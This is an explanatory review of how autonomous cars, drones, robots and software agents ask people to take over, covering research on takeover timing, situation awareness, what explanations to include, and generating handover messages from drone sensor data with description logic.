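# Explaining why an autonomous system is asking a person to take over

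## What happens when an autonomous system asks a person to take over?

Autonomous cars, drones, robots and software agents do much of their work without a person at the controls, but all of them sometimes reach situations they cannot handle. A *takeover request* is the system's signal for a person to take control or make a decision. The person who receives it is the *operator* (in a car, the driver). An *explanation* is the part of the request that describes what in the situation or the system led to it. Many requests have no explanation, only a tone and a flashing icon. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have measured how quickly and how well people respond to these requests, mostly since 2015 and mostly with drivers in simulators.

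An explanation can help keep a person who is asked to take over from responding to the wrong problem. *The Design of Informative Take-Over Requests for Semi-Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Gundappa, Ellsiepen et al., 2024) describes a drone that flies mostly by itself and hands control to a remote human controller in critical situations. The drone is flying high, with a mountain ahead, when its sensors detect that strong wind at that altitude is making it unstable, and the system issues a takeover request. The controller sees only the mountain in the drone's camera picture, so they may well conclude that the drone has to climb over it, when it should descend out of the wind.

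A beep, however loud, would get the controller's attention here but wouldn't correct the mistake. The wind speed is already on the screen, as one of ten small icons around the camera picture, but the controller has no hint that wind and altitude are the readings that matter.

### From the signal to the first action

Suppose a driver is playing a game on a tablet while the car drives itself. Researchers call the game a *secondary task*, meaning whatever the operator does while the system is in control. When the car signals the driver to take over, the driver has to notice the signal, stop playing, put the tablet down and look up. The driver then has to make sense of the road and choose between braking and changing lanes. Before doing either, they have to get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals.

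*PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), a standard procedure for testing takeovers in a simulator, reduces the sequence to perception, awareness, decision and action. It adds that some of these processes may run in parallel, so the physical ones can finish first. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) gives a rough timetable from earlier work. A driver looks at the road for 3 to 4 seconds, has hands and feet in place and has pressed a confirmation button after 7 to 8 seconds, and first glances at the mirrors and instruments after 12 to 15. On that timetable, the driver is controlling the car several seconds before knowing what is behind it.

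The drone controller's problem arises between looking at the screen and deciding what to do. The controller can notice the request at once, look at the screen, decide firmly and act promptly, and the drone can still climb further into the wind.

### What the operator has to get back

The controller in that case lacks *situation awareness*. Mica Endsley's 1995 theory divides it into three levels, which *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) lists as perceiving the elements of the environment, comprehending their significance and anticipating their future state. A controller who sees the mountain and reads the altitude and wind speed has the first level. The controller needs the second to understand that the wind at this height is shaking the drone, and the third to foresee that climbing will not help.

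This kind of awareness quickly becomes outdated when a person stops watching, because other cars change lanes and the wind picks up. Researchers describe such a person as *out of the loop*, which for Schömig and colleagues means neither physically controlling the vehicle nor monitoring the driving situation. Regaining awareness takes time. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which drivers watched traffic videos of different lengths and then reconstructed the scene. They needed at least 7 seconds to get its basic layout right, and their estimates of speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

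Whether a driver may stop watching the road depends on the level of automation. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades cars from Level 0 to Level 5, and the important difference for takeovers is between Levels 2 and 3. At Level 2, the driver must monitor the road and be ready to intervene at any moment, even without a request. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, and the system must issue a request when it reaches its limits. A UN regulation also governs what the car does if nobody responds. A Level 3 driver is therefore allowed to lose situation awareness but must regain it within seconds of a request, which may come at any time.

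### How long people have and how long they take

The *time budget* is the time between the takeover request and the moment the situation becomes critical. In a car it follows from distance and speed. In the test by Schömig and colleagues, the car is travelling at 100 km/h when the request is made and an obstacle appears 221 metres ahead, which gives the driver 8 seconds. *Takeover time* runs from the request to the operator's first deliberate control action. Many researchers stop measuring when the driver has turned the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pushed the brake pedal past 10 percent of its travel, because anything smaller could be an accidental touch or a small correction. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that some studies instead stop as soon as the hands are on the wheel, which it regards as closer to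 a reflex than to conscious control.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) gives the figures that later authors quote most readily. Across 25 studies, the mean time budget was 6.37 seconds and the mean takeover time was 2.96 seconds, both with a wide spread (standard deviations of 5.36 and 1.96). Zhang, Zeng and colleagues compare the 2.96 seconds with the 7 seconds people need to understand the basic layout of a scene. By that comparison, drivers usually seem to act before they understand the scene. The comparison is loose, since reconstructing a scene from a video is harder than avoiding one obstacle, but it still suggests that many of these drivers acted with a very incomplete understanding of the scene.

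Earlier research had concentrated on urgent situations, so Eriksson and Stanton ran an experiment without any emergency. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and took over when prompted. Their takeover times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and the newspaper readers were slower and varied more. In *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report that having no time pressure delayed takeover by a median of 2.1 to 3.5 seconds, depending on what the driver was doing. They also repeat the warning that designing for the average driver leaves out a large part of the driving population.

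People use more time if they have it, and Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested whether they also drive better in *Take over!* (2013). They put 32 BMW employees in the company's simulator, on a three-lane motorway at up to 120 km/h, gave them a visually demanding task and told them that the automation was flawless and would alert them if they had to take over. Then a tone and an icon announced the takeover request, and the vehicle in front swerved aside to reveal crashed cars blocking the lane. Half of the drivers had 5 seconds before they would hit the cars, and half had 7.

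The drivers with 5 seconds braked after 2.06 seconds on average and steered after 2.27, while those with 7 seconds braked after 3.10 and steered after 3.65. The 5-second group drove worse: they checked mirrors and looked over their shoulders less, and three of them made needless full stops or swerved onto the hard shoulder. But the sample was small (28 drivers, after the researchers excluded four who had paid extra attention to the scene), and the car's acceleration, used to measure how violently the drivers manoeuvred, did not differ significantly between the two groups (6.81 against 5.67 m/s², p = 0.419). The contrast with a group who had driven manually all along and met the same crash is better supported. The manual drivers' accelerations were less than half as high as those of the drivers taking over with 5 seconds, and less than a third as high with 7, so the two extra seconds did not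 make up for not having been driving beforehand.

In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) pooled 520 mean takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. These averaged 2.72 seconds and ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment in which the request was a 60-second countdown. Their most informative comparisons are between two conditions in the same experiment that differ in only one respect.

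| What differed between the two conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer rather than shorter time budget | +1.35 s |
| Secondary task on a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual secondary task with hands free, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a purely visual request (five or fewer studies) | −1.41 s |
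| Other traffic on the road, against none (five or fewer studies) | +0.49 s |

Zhang and colleagues explain the effect of the time budget by distinguishing between being able to respond quickly and having a reason to. A driver with plenty of time can check the mirrors and shift into a proper driving position first, so a long takeover time may be a sign of care.

The meta-analysis found that adding one kind of explanation to the request, the location of the hazard, did not shorten mean takeover time. The researchers do not conclude that this information is useless, because it might improve how the driver responds without making the response faster, and they had no data on the quality of the response.

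The review by Liang and colleagues, published in June 2026, covers 100 articles and does not recommend a single time budget. Researchers suggest budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because their experiments differ and partly because the right budget depends on speed. One team found 7 seconds too long at 80 km/h but about right between 100 and 130 km/h. Liang and colleagues describe the relation between budget and outcome as an inverted U, based on a qualitative reading of the literature rather than a curve fitted to data. A budget shorter than the driver's takeover time is dangerous. Outcomes improve with longer budgets, then worsen when the budget becomes very long, since drivers may take an early request for a false alarm. The review proposes predicting each driver's takeover time and adding a buffer. In the studies it tabulates, the takeover time averages 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00,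 so most of a sufficient budget is time after the driver's first action.

Drivers of real cars do not always get that much time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two cars that issued the request, on average, 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before they left their lane. Both times are shorter than the fastest mean takeover time in the meta-analysis, and too short for any wording of the request to help the driver.

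### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

*Takeover quality* is how well the operator handles the situation after taking over. Researchers measure it for a driver by collisions, steering, braking or mirror checks, and for the drone controller by whether they choose the correct manoeuvre. In Gold's study, drivers' takeover quality fell as their takeover time improved, which is one of several reasons not to judge a takeover by its speed.

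Zhang and colleagues point out that average takeover times can be a misleading guide to safety, because collision risk depends on outliers, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. They add that the average leaves out participants who never respond, which makes it look better than it is. Their figures also come almost entirely from simulators, where nobody can get hurt and drivers may feel less pressure to hurry. They expect the direction of the effects to hold on the road, but not necessarily the exact times.

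Takeover time is measured only up to the driver's first deliberate input, so it leaves out what happens afterward. Gruden and colleagues combined data from two simulator experiments and found that steering and speed took 8 to 10 seconds to settle after the takeover, while heart rate and skin conductance took longer. In an earlier study, they found that some drivers pressed the brake and then did nothing else to avoid the collision, which would be a successful response if judged by takeover time alone.

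The quality of a takeover is harder to measure than its speed, and there is no agreed way to do it. Liang and colleagues collected 38 indicators of how a takeover went, some of which conflict. For example, a driver may achieve a large safety margin to the obstacle by braking so abruptly that the takeover is unpleasant.

Whether an explanation appears to help depends almost entirely on what is measured. The spoken sentence about wind and altitude in the drone study lasts 3.2 seconds, longer than the average driver's takeover time. An operator who listens to the whole sentence before acting will look slow, and an experimenter who measures only response time would have to count the explanation as a failure even if it kept the drone from climbing.

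### Four operators

Nearly all of these timings come from drivers, who are in some ways the best-informed operators. A driver can often see the obstacle that caused the request by looking up, though some causes, such as a failed sensor, aren't visible from the driver's seat. Drivers have little time to respond, however, because a car at motorway speed covers about 30 metres every second.

A remote drone controller has only the camera picture and the icons to go on, and has more possible responses than a driver does. The controller may also have less training than a driver. Gundappa and colleagues allowed 17 seconds in all, 10 for the request and up to 7 for the reaction. They expect the findings from driving to apply to drones, except that the controller has more sources of information to take in first.

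A person who supervises several robots, such as a dozen in a warehouse, may not be thinking about a particular robot when it asks for help. The supervisor has to find out which robot it is, where it is and what it was doing, using a map and a camera that may point the wrong way. But a wheeled robot can often just stop. If it can do so safely, the supervisor has minutes to respond, and a slow response leaves an aisle blocked.

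A software agent is a program that carries out tasks such as editing code or booking travel. If it stops to ask whether it may delete a folder, the user can usually wait until the next morning to answer. The three levels of awareness still apply: the user needs to know what the agent has done so far, what the folder is for, and what will happen if they say yes. But unlike a driver, who can check the road through the windscreen, the user can't see the situation directly. Unless they go through the files and logs, the agent's message is their only information about it.

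## Which parts of the situation need explaining?

A takeover request can include only a few of the facts the system has about its situation, so the designer has to choose which ones. The table lists eight kinds of content, with invented messages for the drone in the wind and the level of situation awareness that each kind would mainly support.

| Content | Sample message | Level of awareness |
|---|---|---|
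| Cause outside the system | "Strong wind at this altitude is making the drone unstable." | Comprehension |
| Fault or limit inside the system | "The altitude sensor has failed." | Perception |
| What the system is doing | "The drone is hovering." | Perception |
| What will happen next | "The drone will drift into the mountain in 20 seconds." | Projection |
| What the operator should do | "Descend 50 metres." | None |
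| Which options are open or closed | "You can descend or turn back, but not climb." | Projection |
| How sure the system is | "The wind reading may be wrong." | Any |
| What led up to the moment | "The wind has been rising for two minutes." | Comprehension |

The level depends on the wording. For example, "Wind 15 metres per second" would help the controller only with perception. An instruction has no level, since an operator can follow it without understanding the situation.

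### When each kind of content is needed

A designer can safely leave an external cause out of the explanation only if the operator would identify it without help. A driver who looks up and sees crashed cars across the lane doesn't need a spoken alert about the obstacle. But an operator can mistake something in plain view for the cause, as the drone controller may with the mountain.

Faults inside the system are much harder to see. If a car's radar fails on an empty road, the driver looks up, finds nothing wrong and may take the request for a false alarm. In *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) include sensor failure among the few occasions that call for an alert, and warn that a constant flow of explanations can overload a driver. Drivers can also suspect a fault when there is none. In *Investigating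 Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving*, Avetisyan, Ayoub and Zhou (2022) point out that drivers who don't know the situation tend to interpret a car's unexpected behaviour as a malfunction. A driver who is told that an ambulance is approaching can rule out a malfunction.

Drivers can feel the car braking, so the system usually doesn't need to report it, but they can't feel whether the automation is still steering. A remote operator can't feel the car's motion at all. A driver heading for an obstacle knows the danger but may not know that the car will stop in its lane if nobody responds.

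Instructions are most useful to an operator who has little training or only a few seconds. They are also the riskiest information to include, because a system that has misjudged the situation will probably recommend the wrong action too. A list of options leaves the decision with the operator, and is most important when an option looks available but isn't, or can't be undone. For example, a user whose software agent asks about deleting a folder needs to know whether there is a backup.

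The system's confidence matters when the operator can't check its claim by looking. The past matters when it shows a trend or rules something out. For example, a supervisor who knows that a warehouse robot has already tried twice to reverse won't tell it to reverse again. Researchers at Saarland University are working on this for people who oversee several drones. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control*, a project description from the German research foundation (DFG), lists explaining the relevant past and the foreseeable future, as well as the current state, as one of the project's goals.

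### "Car is braking" or "Obstacle ahead"

Much of the later work on explanations in cars starts from an experiment in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014). In it, 64 students aged 18 to 27 drove a 12-kilometre simulated course in a car that braked by itself when debris or a pedestrian suddenly appeared in the road. One group heard "Car is braking", which the researchers call "how" information, and another heard "Obstacle ahead", which they call "why" information. A third group heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and the rest heard nothing.

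Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both the action and the reason. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" made drivers feel the car was in charge, so they became passive even about the steering, which was still their job. The messages had no significant effect on the other five measures of driving, including collisions and speeding.

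This is weaker evidence for giving reasons than people often assume. Among drivers who heard nothing about the braking, adding "Obstacle ahead" made no difference to how often they left the road. That is unsurprising, since the obstacle was in front of them. But they were more accepting of the car when they heard the reason (an acceptance score of 24.32, compared with 21.35 without it).

Koo and colleagues also report that the combined message made drivers anxious, which would make the safest message the least pleasant. That finding calls for some caution because the scores run in the opposite direction to the scale the paper describes, on which a higher number means a better feeling. The paper also gives the wrong significance level. It reports a p-value below 0.001, but its statistic, F(1,60) = 5.90, corresponds to about 0.02.

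The students were driving throughout, and the car intervened. Control also passed from driver to car in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving*, a 2025 simulator experiment by Dixon, Schneider and colleagues. The car either blocked the driver's input or took control away, and the 46 participants then read one of three text messages. They understood the intervention better, trusted the car more and relied on it more appropriately when the message gave the reason for it instead of describing who had control. But their opinion of the car's behaviour depended mostly on the driving scenario and only slightly on the text.

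A takeover request has to make clear who has control. A driver who is getting control back has to know which parts of the driving are now theirs, whereas a driver whose car has just taken control has no manoeuvre to choose and mainly wants to know whether the car was right to intervene.

*Designing Alert Systems in Takeover Transitions* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) compared takeover requests in Level 3 driving that gave the reason for the request, the car's upcoming action, or both. Avetisyan and colleagues report that drivers found the alerts easier to use and more useful when they included the upcoming action, with or without the reason. They infer only that this could lead to better takeovers.

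This doesn't necessarily contradict Koo's experiment, in which a description of the car's action was the worst message. Koo's drivers could feel the braking as they heard about it, but a driver can't feel something the car hasn't done yet.

### Two ways to divide the content

Avetisyan and colleagues based their own messages on Endsley's three levels to test whether each level adds to the operator's awareness. They showed 340 online participants six simulated videos of an automated car doing something unexpected. In one, the car stops abruptly and waits until a pedestrian crosses behind a bus. The perception message for this scene was "Running pedestrian detected". The comprehension message added that the pedestrian intended to cross, and the projection message added that the risk of hitting them was 90 percent. A control group got no explanation. The videos stopped partway through for three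 multiple-choice questions, one about each level.

Participants who received any explanation scored higher than the control group. The effect was large, with the level of explanation accounting for about a quarter of the variation in scores. But scores did not differ significantly between the three kinds of message, even between the one that named only the pedestrian and the one that named the pedestrian, the intention and the risk.

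Avetisyan and colleagues suggest that the videos were too short and unrealistic to engage people fully, and that participants could watch the road continuously because they had no secondary task. They also think that people who read about the pedestrian's intention could work out the risk for themselves. The questions may also have been part of the problem. One question in the practice video was which road user was in front of the car, and a message that names the pedestrian gives away the answer to such a question. Since each longer message contained the shorter ones, the experiment can't show whether a prediction would work on its own.

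The comprehension messages produced the most trust, but they also took more mental effort than the perception messages or no explanation. Neither result shows that people would have taken over better, because nobody had to take over.

Researchers also disagree about what belongs at each level. Avetisyan and colleagues put objects on the road at the perception level. Atakishiyev and colleagues put the car's chosen action there, the reason for that action at the comprehension level, and what the car would do if the scene changed at the projection level. They think the action and the reason probably matter more to people in a car than what the car would do in a different scene. A designer who reads that comprehension messages work best should therefore check what those messages contained.

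The main rival to Endsley's scheme is the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It borrows the three levels but applies them to the machine, which it calls the agent. The operator should know the agent's current actions and goals, then the reasons for its actions, and then the outcomes it predicts, including how uncertain those predictions are. Under this model, a request from the drone might begin with its destination and planned route, and give the wind as the reason it can't keep to them.

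Chen's model suits a supervisor who answers the machine and then lets it continue, since that person is approving or changing a plan. It suits a driver less well, because once the driver has taken over, the car's plan no longer matters much and the driver needs to understand the road. The plan still matters if the system keeps part of the job, for example by continuing to steer while the driver brakes.

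### When the system needs an answer

Robots and software agents often need an answer from the operator and can then continue on their own. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) describes robots that explain their problem and request instructions, ask about the specific ambiguity blocking them, or offer the actions they are most confident in. A message like "The robot can't find the box" leaves the operator to find out why, while "Did you mean the box on the left or the one on the right?" needs almost no further explanation, as long as one of the two is correct.

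Mathematics can help a robot choose which ambiguity to ask about. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh, 2026) uses *information gain*, the average amount by which an answer reduces the robot's uncertainty. Suppose a person asks for "the cup" and the robot sees four, each equally likely to be the one the person wants. Two are red and two are blue, and three have handles. Four equally likely cups amount to 2 bits of uncertainty. An answer about colour always leaves two cups, or 1 bit, so the gain is 1 bit. An answer about handles leaves three cups three-quarters of the time and one cup otherwise, which averages 1.19 bits. The gain is then only 0.81 bits, so the robot should ask about colour.

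Terashima and colleagues add a second criterion, how easily a person can answer, because people can still answer wrongly or hesitantly when a question is efficient in theory. A takeover request has the same problem when it includes a sensor code that only an engineer would understand.

Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso published *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* in 2009 and further experiments in 2012. Goodwin (2012) summarises the later work in a short blog post, *Ask The Right Question*. The participants were busy with timed tasks and were free to ignore the robot. In one experiment, the robot was leading them through a building and could ask for help finding a room. People took more care over their answers when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to be aware that it was uncertain. The robot also had to put its question in context to get correct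 answers. For example, a person in a corridor can hardly say which door is right without knowing where the robot is trying to go.

A system can also express its uncertainty as a number. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) compares several kinds of information about robots that run on large general-purpose models. Only the estimated success rate for the task significantly improved people's predictions of whether the robot would succeed, and even with it they were right only 61.9 percent of the time. When participants were asked what else would be useful, the most common request, from 38 of them, was for more of the same kinds of information, such as further examples of likely failures. People therefore ask for information that doesn't measurably help them, which is a reason not to rely on operator surveys to decide what needs explaining.

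### What people tell each other at a handover

Doctors, pilots and control room staff also hand over work to someone who has not been following it. In hospitals, a common checklist called SBAR has the outgoing person describe the situation, the background, their assessment and their recommendation. Pilots swap control through a fixed exchange, in which one announces that the other has control and the other confirms it. Clark, Stanton and Revell review such practices in *Conditionally and highly automated vehicle handover* and report that nuclear power plant staff verify that the incoming operator is aware of the situation. Across these fields, they find structured checklists, two-way conversation and good knowledge of earlier events.

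A machine can fill in much of SBAR's situation and background from its sensors and logs. The assessment is harder, because a system that requests a takeover may not have identified what is wrong. The system can make a recommendation only if it has information about what a person could do that it can't. A nurse can also mention a suspicion that no instrument has recorded, which a machine can't do.

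Clark and colleagues tested a driving checklist on 40 drivers, who worked in pairs in a simulated car with two steering wheels. They took turns playing the automation and handing control to their partner. The checklist began with an instruction to put hands and feet on the controls, then covered hazards, lane, fuel, speed, exit and the action to take. A car could supply nearly all of this information from its sensors and a map.

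The pairs tried four methods. In two of them, the outgoing driver went through the checklist, and the incoming driver repeated each item in one and answered questions about it in the other. In the third, the incoming driver asked whatever they liked. The last was a 60-second countdown with no information about the road. Before and after these, the pairs could hand over in any way they chose.

When the drivers were first free to hand over however they liked, they explained very little. In 85 percent of these handovers, one driver only announced the change and the other confirmed it. After the drivers had tried the four methods, the share of such handovers fell to 30 percent, and the average number of kinds of information they passed on rose from 0.39 to 1.6. Speed, other vehicles and position on the road were among the most common kinds. The action was the least common checklist item, probably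 because both drivers already knew they were supposed to move into the left lane. Some drivers also mentioned weather and traffic, which weren't on the checklist.

Drivers found it less demanding to ask their own questions than to go through the checklist, and they asked about immediate threats, speed and what was coming up. Many found repeating items back annoying, and nobody did it when they had a choice. The countdown was quick, but eight drivers called it unsafe. Participants sat in pairs, side by side, and could both watch the road, so they had less to find out than a driver who has been playing a game.

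Clark and colleagues warn that if drivers have to ask for information, they may never hear an essential fact. A driver who doesn't know that a sensor has failed, for example, won't ask about sensors. The machine also has to handle questions that rest on a mistake. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, on five traffic scenes. It seemed to answer ordinary questions correctly but failed on trick questions, such as why a car is turning left when it is turning right. This was a very small test of a model that is now old, but a confused operator is likely to ask this kind of question. The drone controller might ask how far to climb to clear the mountain, and a good answer would first have to tell them about the wind.

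### How to choose

The rule that best fits these findings is to include only facts that the operator can't see and that would change their choice of action. The request can leave out the mountain, which is already in the picture. It can also leave out a full battery, which isn't in the picture but doesn't affect whether to climb or descend. The wind meets both conditions even though its speed is on the screen, because the operator is unlikely to connect the wind icon with the request in time.

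Decision theorists would describe this in terms of the *value of information*, which is how much better a person's choice turns out, on average, when they know a fact than when they don't. Suppose six in ten controllers would climb if they heard only a beep, but one in ten would if they also heard about the wind. The explanation would prevent five wrong manoeuvres in every ten requests. If six in ten still climbed after hearing about the battery, that message would only have taken up their time.

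Several results fit the idea that an explanation should tell drivers what they don't already know. Drivers in Koo's study gained nothing from "Obstacle ahead" when they could see the obstacle, and did worst when told only that the car was braking, which they could feel. Drivers in Du's study valued hearing what the car was about to do, which they had no other way to know. Drivers in Clark's study asked about what lay ahead and seldom told each other about an action they both already knew about.

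Other results fit the rule less well. In Koo's study, the message that led to the safest driving combined two facts that the drivers could have found out for themselves. Most likely, the reason it gave kept them from leaving everything to the car, and the rule doesn't cover this kind of effect on attitude. In the experiment by Avetisyan and colleagues, messages that gave participants more to act on raised awareness no more than simply mentioning the pedestrian did, though this is weaker evidence because the participants had nothing to do.

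In the drone study, Gundappa and colleagues found that some participants took in the critical information about a broken camera or propeller and still reacted wrongly. This is a more serious difficulty for the rule, which assumes that an operator who knows the relevant fact can work out what to do. An operator who hasn't learned how a drone behaves with a broken propeller can't do this, so their request should also include the action to take, or at least which options are unavailable.

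None of these experiments gave people the same messages for a visible cause and a hidden one, which would be the most direct test. If the rule is right, giving the driver a reason should improve their response when a sensor has failed on an empty road, but make little difference when a crashed car is blocking the lane.

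## How does sensor data become an explanation in words?

To apply such a rule, a machine needs a procedure for picking the one or two facts worth mentioning out of everything its sensors record, and for turning those facts into a sentence. Computer scientists call the automatic production of sentences from data *natural language generation*. In a takeover request, most of the difficulty is in choosing the facts. A drone's record can contain more than 150 values, nearly all of them normal, and the system has to find the few that explain why it needs a person.

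Researchers at Saarland University and TU Dresden have developed a procedure for turning a drone's sensor data into messages in words. *Logic-Guided Message Generation from Raw Real-Time Sensor Data* (Chang, Kovtunova and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with the message "A tree is in path within 0.3 meter and the battery is low", followed by a request to resume control. The paper doesn't include the data record behind this message, but its rules and examples are detailed enough to reconstruct one.

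### Looking ahead for danger

An autonomous system has to predict a problem early enough for a person to take over. If a drone asks for help when it is 0.3 metres from a tree and moving towards it at one metre per second, a slow walking pace, it would hit the tree in 0.3 seconds. The average driver needs about ten times that long to take over.

*Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for cars that includes a *planner*, a program that works out which actions lead to which results. The planner uses a simplified model of the world, made up of features such as the car's position and speed and actions such as accelerating or changing lanes. It simulates what the car is about to do and passes the predicted states to another program, which searches them for dangerous situations and reports a level of criticality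 based on how many it finds and how severe they are. If the car is heading for danger, the planner checks whether a different course of action would avoid it, which may make some takeover requests unnecessary.

A planner can predict only what its model covers. If the model leaves out wind, the planner cannot predict that wind is about to make a drone unstable. The design is also untested, since Wiehr and colleagues present only the architecture and a plan for an experiment. The drone system that Chang and colleagues built has no planner and instead checks a record of up to ten seconds of flight for signs of danger.

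### From numbers to a critical situation

Both systems detect danger using *description logic*, a family of formal languages for writing definitions and rules from which a computer can draw conclusions. A collection of such statements about one subject is an *ontology*. Chang and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, with 62 terms and 55 rules. Two of the rules are:

- Foggy ⊑ LowVisibility
- ∃env.LowVisibility ⊓ ∃near.Object ⊑ RiskOfPhysicalDamage

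The sign ⊑ means that anything that fits the description on the left also fits the one on the right, ∃ means "there is some", and ⊓ means "and". So fog is a kind of low visibility, and a drone near an object in low visibility is at risk of damage. A computer can conclude from a record of a drone near a tree in fog that the drone is at risk, although the record contains nothing about visibility or risk.

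The system checks each record for four dangers: physical damage to the drone, internal damage (such as rain getting into a drone that isn't waterproof), injury to people, and loss of the connection. The readings below are invented to fit the message about the tree.

| Reading | Value | Matching term in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Tree, in the flight path | Object in path |
| Distance to the tree | 0.3 m | Reachable |
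| Battery | 20% | Empty battery |
| Altitude | 5 m | Flying |
| Wind speed | 2 m/s | None |
| Temperature | 15 °C | None |
| Frame | Undamaged | None |

*Retrieval-Augmented Modular Prompt Tuning for Low-Resource Data-to-Text Generation* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 combinations of conditions that make a situation critical in this system. The record matches two of them: an object in the flight path at a reachable distance, and a flying drone with an almost empty battery. A battery at 40 percent would be low, which is critical only when combined with another condition, such as cold or high altitude.

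The system then works backward from the danger to the readings that produced it. Borgwardt, Chang and colleagues, in *Logic-Guided Neural Utterance Generation from Drone Sensory Data*, use what logicians call *justifications*. Let T be the rules, R the facts in the record and D the conclusion that the drone is in danger. A set of facts J, taken from R, is a justification for D if

T ∪ J ⊨ D

and no smaller part of J would be enough. The sign ∪ combines the two sets, and ⊨ means that the conclusion follows from them. The invented record has two justifications. One consists of the tree's position in the path and its distance, and the other consists of the altitude and the battery level. Either would be enough on its own, so the system joins them with "or" and discards the wind, the temperature and the frame. It leaves out the rules too, because a handover allows no time to explain the reasoning.

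This removes most of the data. The average record shrinks from about 169 values to just over 3 in the type of environment with the longest records, and from about 13 to 3 in the type with the shortest.

A justification contains the facts required for a proof, which can include facts a person doesn't need. The altitude only establishes that the drone is flying, which the controller already knows. Another of the 17 combinations is a nearby object and an inexperienced pilot, and the corpus includes a message telling the pilot that "the pilot is not experienced", which the pilot presumably knows too.

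A more serious problem is that the system can name only causes that someone has written a rule for. Strong wind appears in only one of the 17 combinations, together with a weak battery. Suppose the drone from the first example, shaking in the wind with a mountain ahead, has a full battery. If the mountain is close enough to count as reachable, the message will include the mountain but not the wind, which will encourage the controller to make the wrong manoeuvre. An engineer could add a rule that strong wind at high altitude is dangerous, and anyone who can read the ontology could check it. The message would then include both the wind and the mountain, but the controller would still have to work out which matters more.

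### From facts to a sentence

Language generation systems traditionally divide the remaining work into content planning, sentence planning and *realisation*, the step that produces grammatical text. Content planning includes *content selection*, which decides what to mention. Here, the justifications already determine most of the content, and omitting the altitude from the explanation completes the selection.

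Content planning also covers the order of the facts. The logic assigns each physical danger a level of urgency. Chang and colleagues use "advisory" for dangers that call for a prompt decision about the flight course, such as the tree, and "informative" for a poor internal state, such as a low battery. If both apply, the whole situation counts as advisory. Mentioning the tree first makes sense because the pilot may have time to hear only one fact.

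People who explain their driving use a similar order. For *From Spoken Thoughts to Automated Driving Commentary*, Omeiza, Anjomshoae and colleagues (2022) recorded an advanced driving instructor thinking aloud as he drove in London. He usually said what he had seen, then what he planned to do, and saved general remarks for when the car was moving steadily. He described other road users by type, action and location. When he saw several things at once, he picked the most relevant.

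Omeiza and colleagues imitate that selection with a numerical rule. Their program estimates how much each possible cause contributed to the car's action, keeps the largest contributor, and adds any other that is more than half as large. If a pedestrian scores 0.6, a queue of traffic 0.4 and a parked van 0.1, the explanation mentions the pedestrian and the queue. Human judges found the program's explanations of stopping and moving clearer and more plausible than those of lane changes.

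In sentence planning, the system decides how to divide the facts into sentences. The tree and the battery are unrelated, but each takes only a few words, so one sentence with "and" can cover both. The system must also choose words for the values. In the published message, the distance stays a number while the battery level becomes "low". That word is quicker to understand than a number, but it doesn't indicate whether the drone has one minute of flight left or ten.

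Realisation supplies articles, verb forms and word order. In *Plan Verbalisation for Robots Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Gavriilidis, Carreno and colleagues do this for an underwater robot with SimpleNLG, a software library that handles grammar. Their system turns the plan entry "navigation (auv wp0 wp10)" into "auv has started moving from wp0 to wp10". The sentence is grammatically correct but of little use to an operator who doesn't know where wp10 is.

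### Why put logic between the data and the text?

A neural network can learn to turn the record directly into the message, without any rules. Chang and colleagues give several reasons why this *end-to-end* approach works badly for drones. The number of objects varies between records, and their order may affect the network even though it shouldn't affect the message. Irrelevant values can also end up in the text. Long records require much more computation, because part of the work in a transformer, the usual type of language model, grows with the square of the input's length. If that length is proportional to the number of values, cutting a record from 169 values to 3.26 reduces this part of the computation by a factor of about 2,700, which should make the system faster.

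To compare the two approaches, Borgwardt and colleagues built a corpus of 316 short video clips from eight types of environment, including cities, deserts and oceans. Each clip comes with a data record, the facts the logic selected and a handover message written by a human expert. People created the data records by watching the videos, some of which came from a simulator, and filling in readings that a drone could plausibly have recorded, so the data did not come from sensors, despite the paper's title. The researchers also worked out the consequences of the rules by hand and coded them as spreadsheet-style scripts, so the experiment didn't test a logical reasoner running during a flight. Checking a fixed list of conditions takes a small fraction of a second, but reasoning with a larger ontology could take longer.

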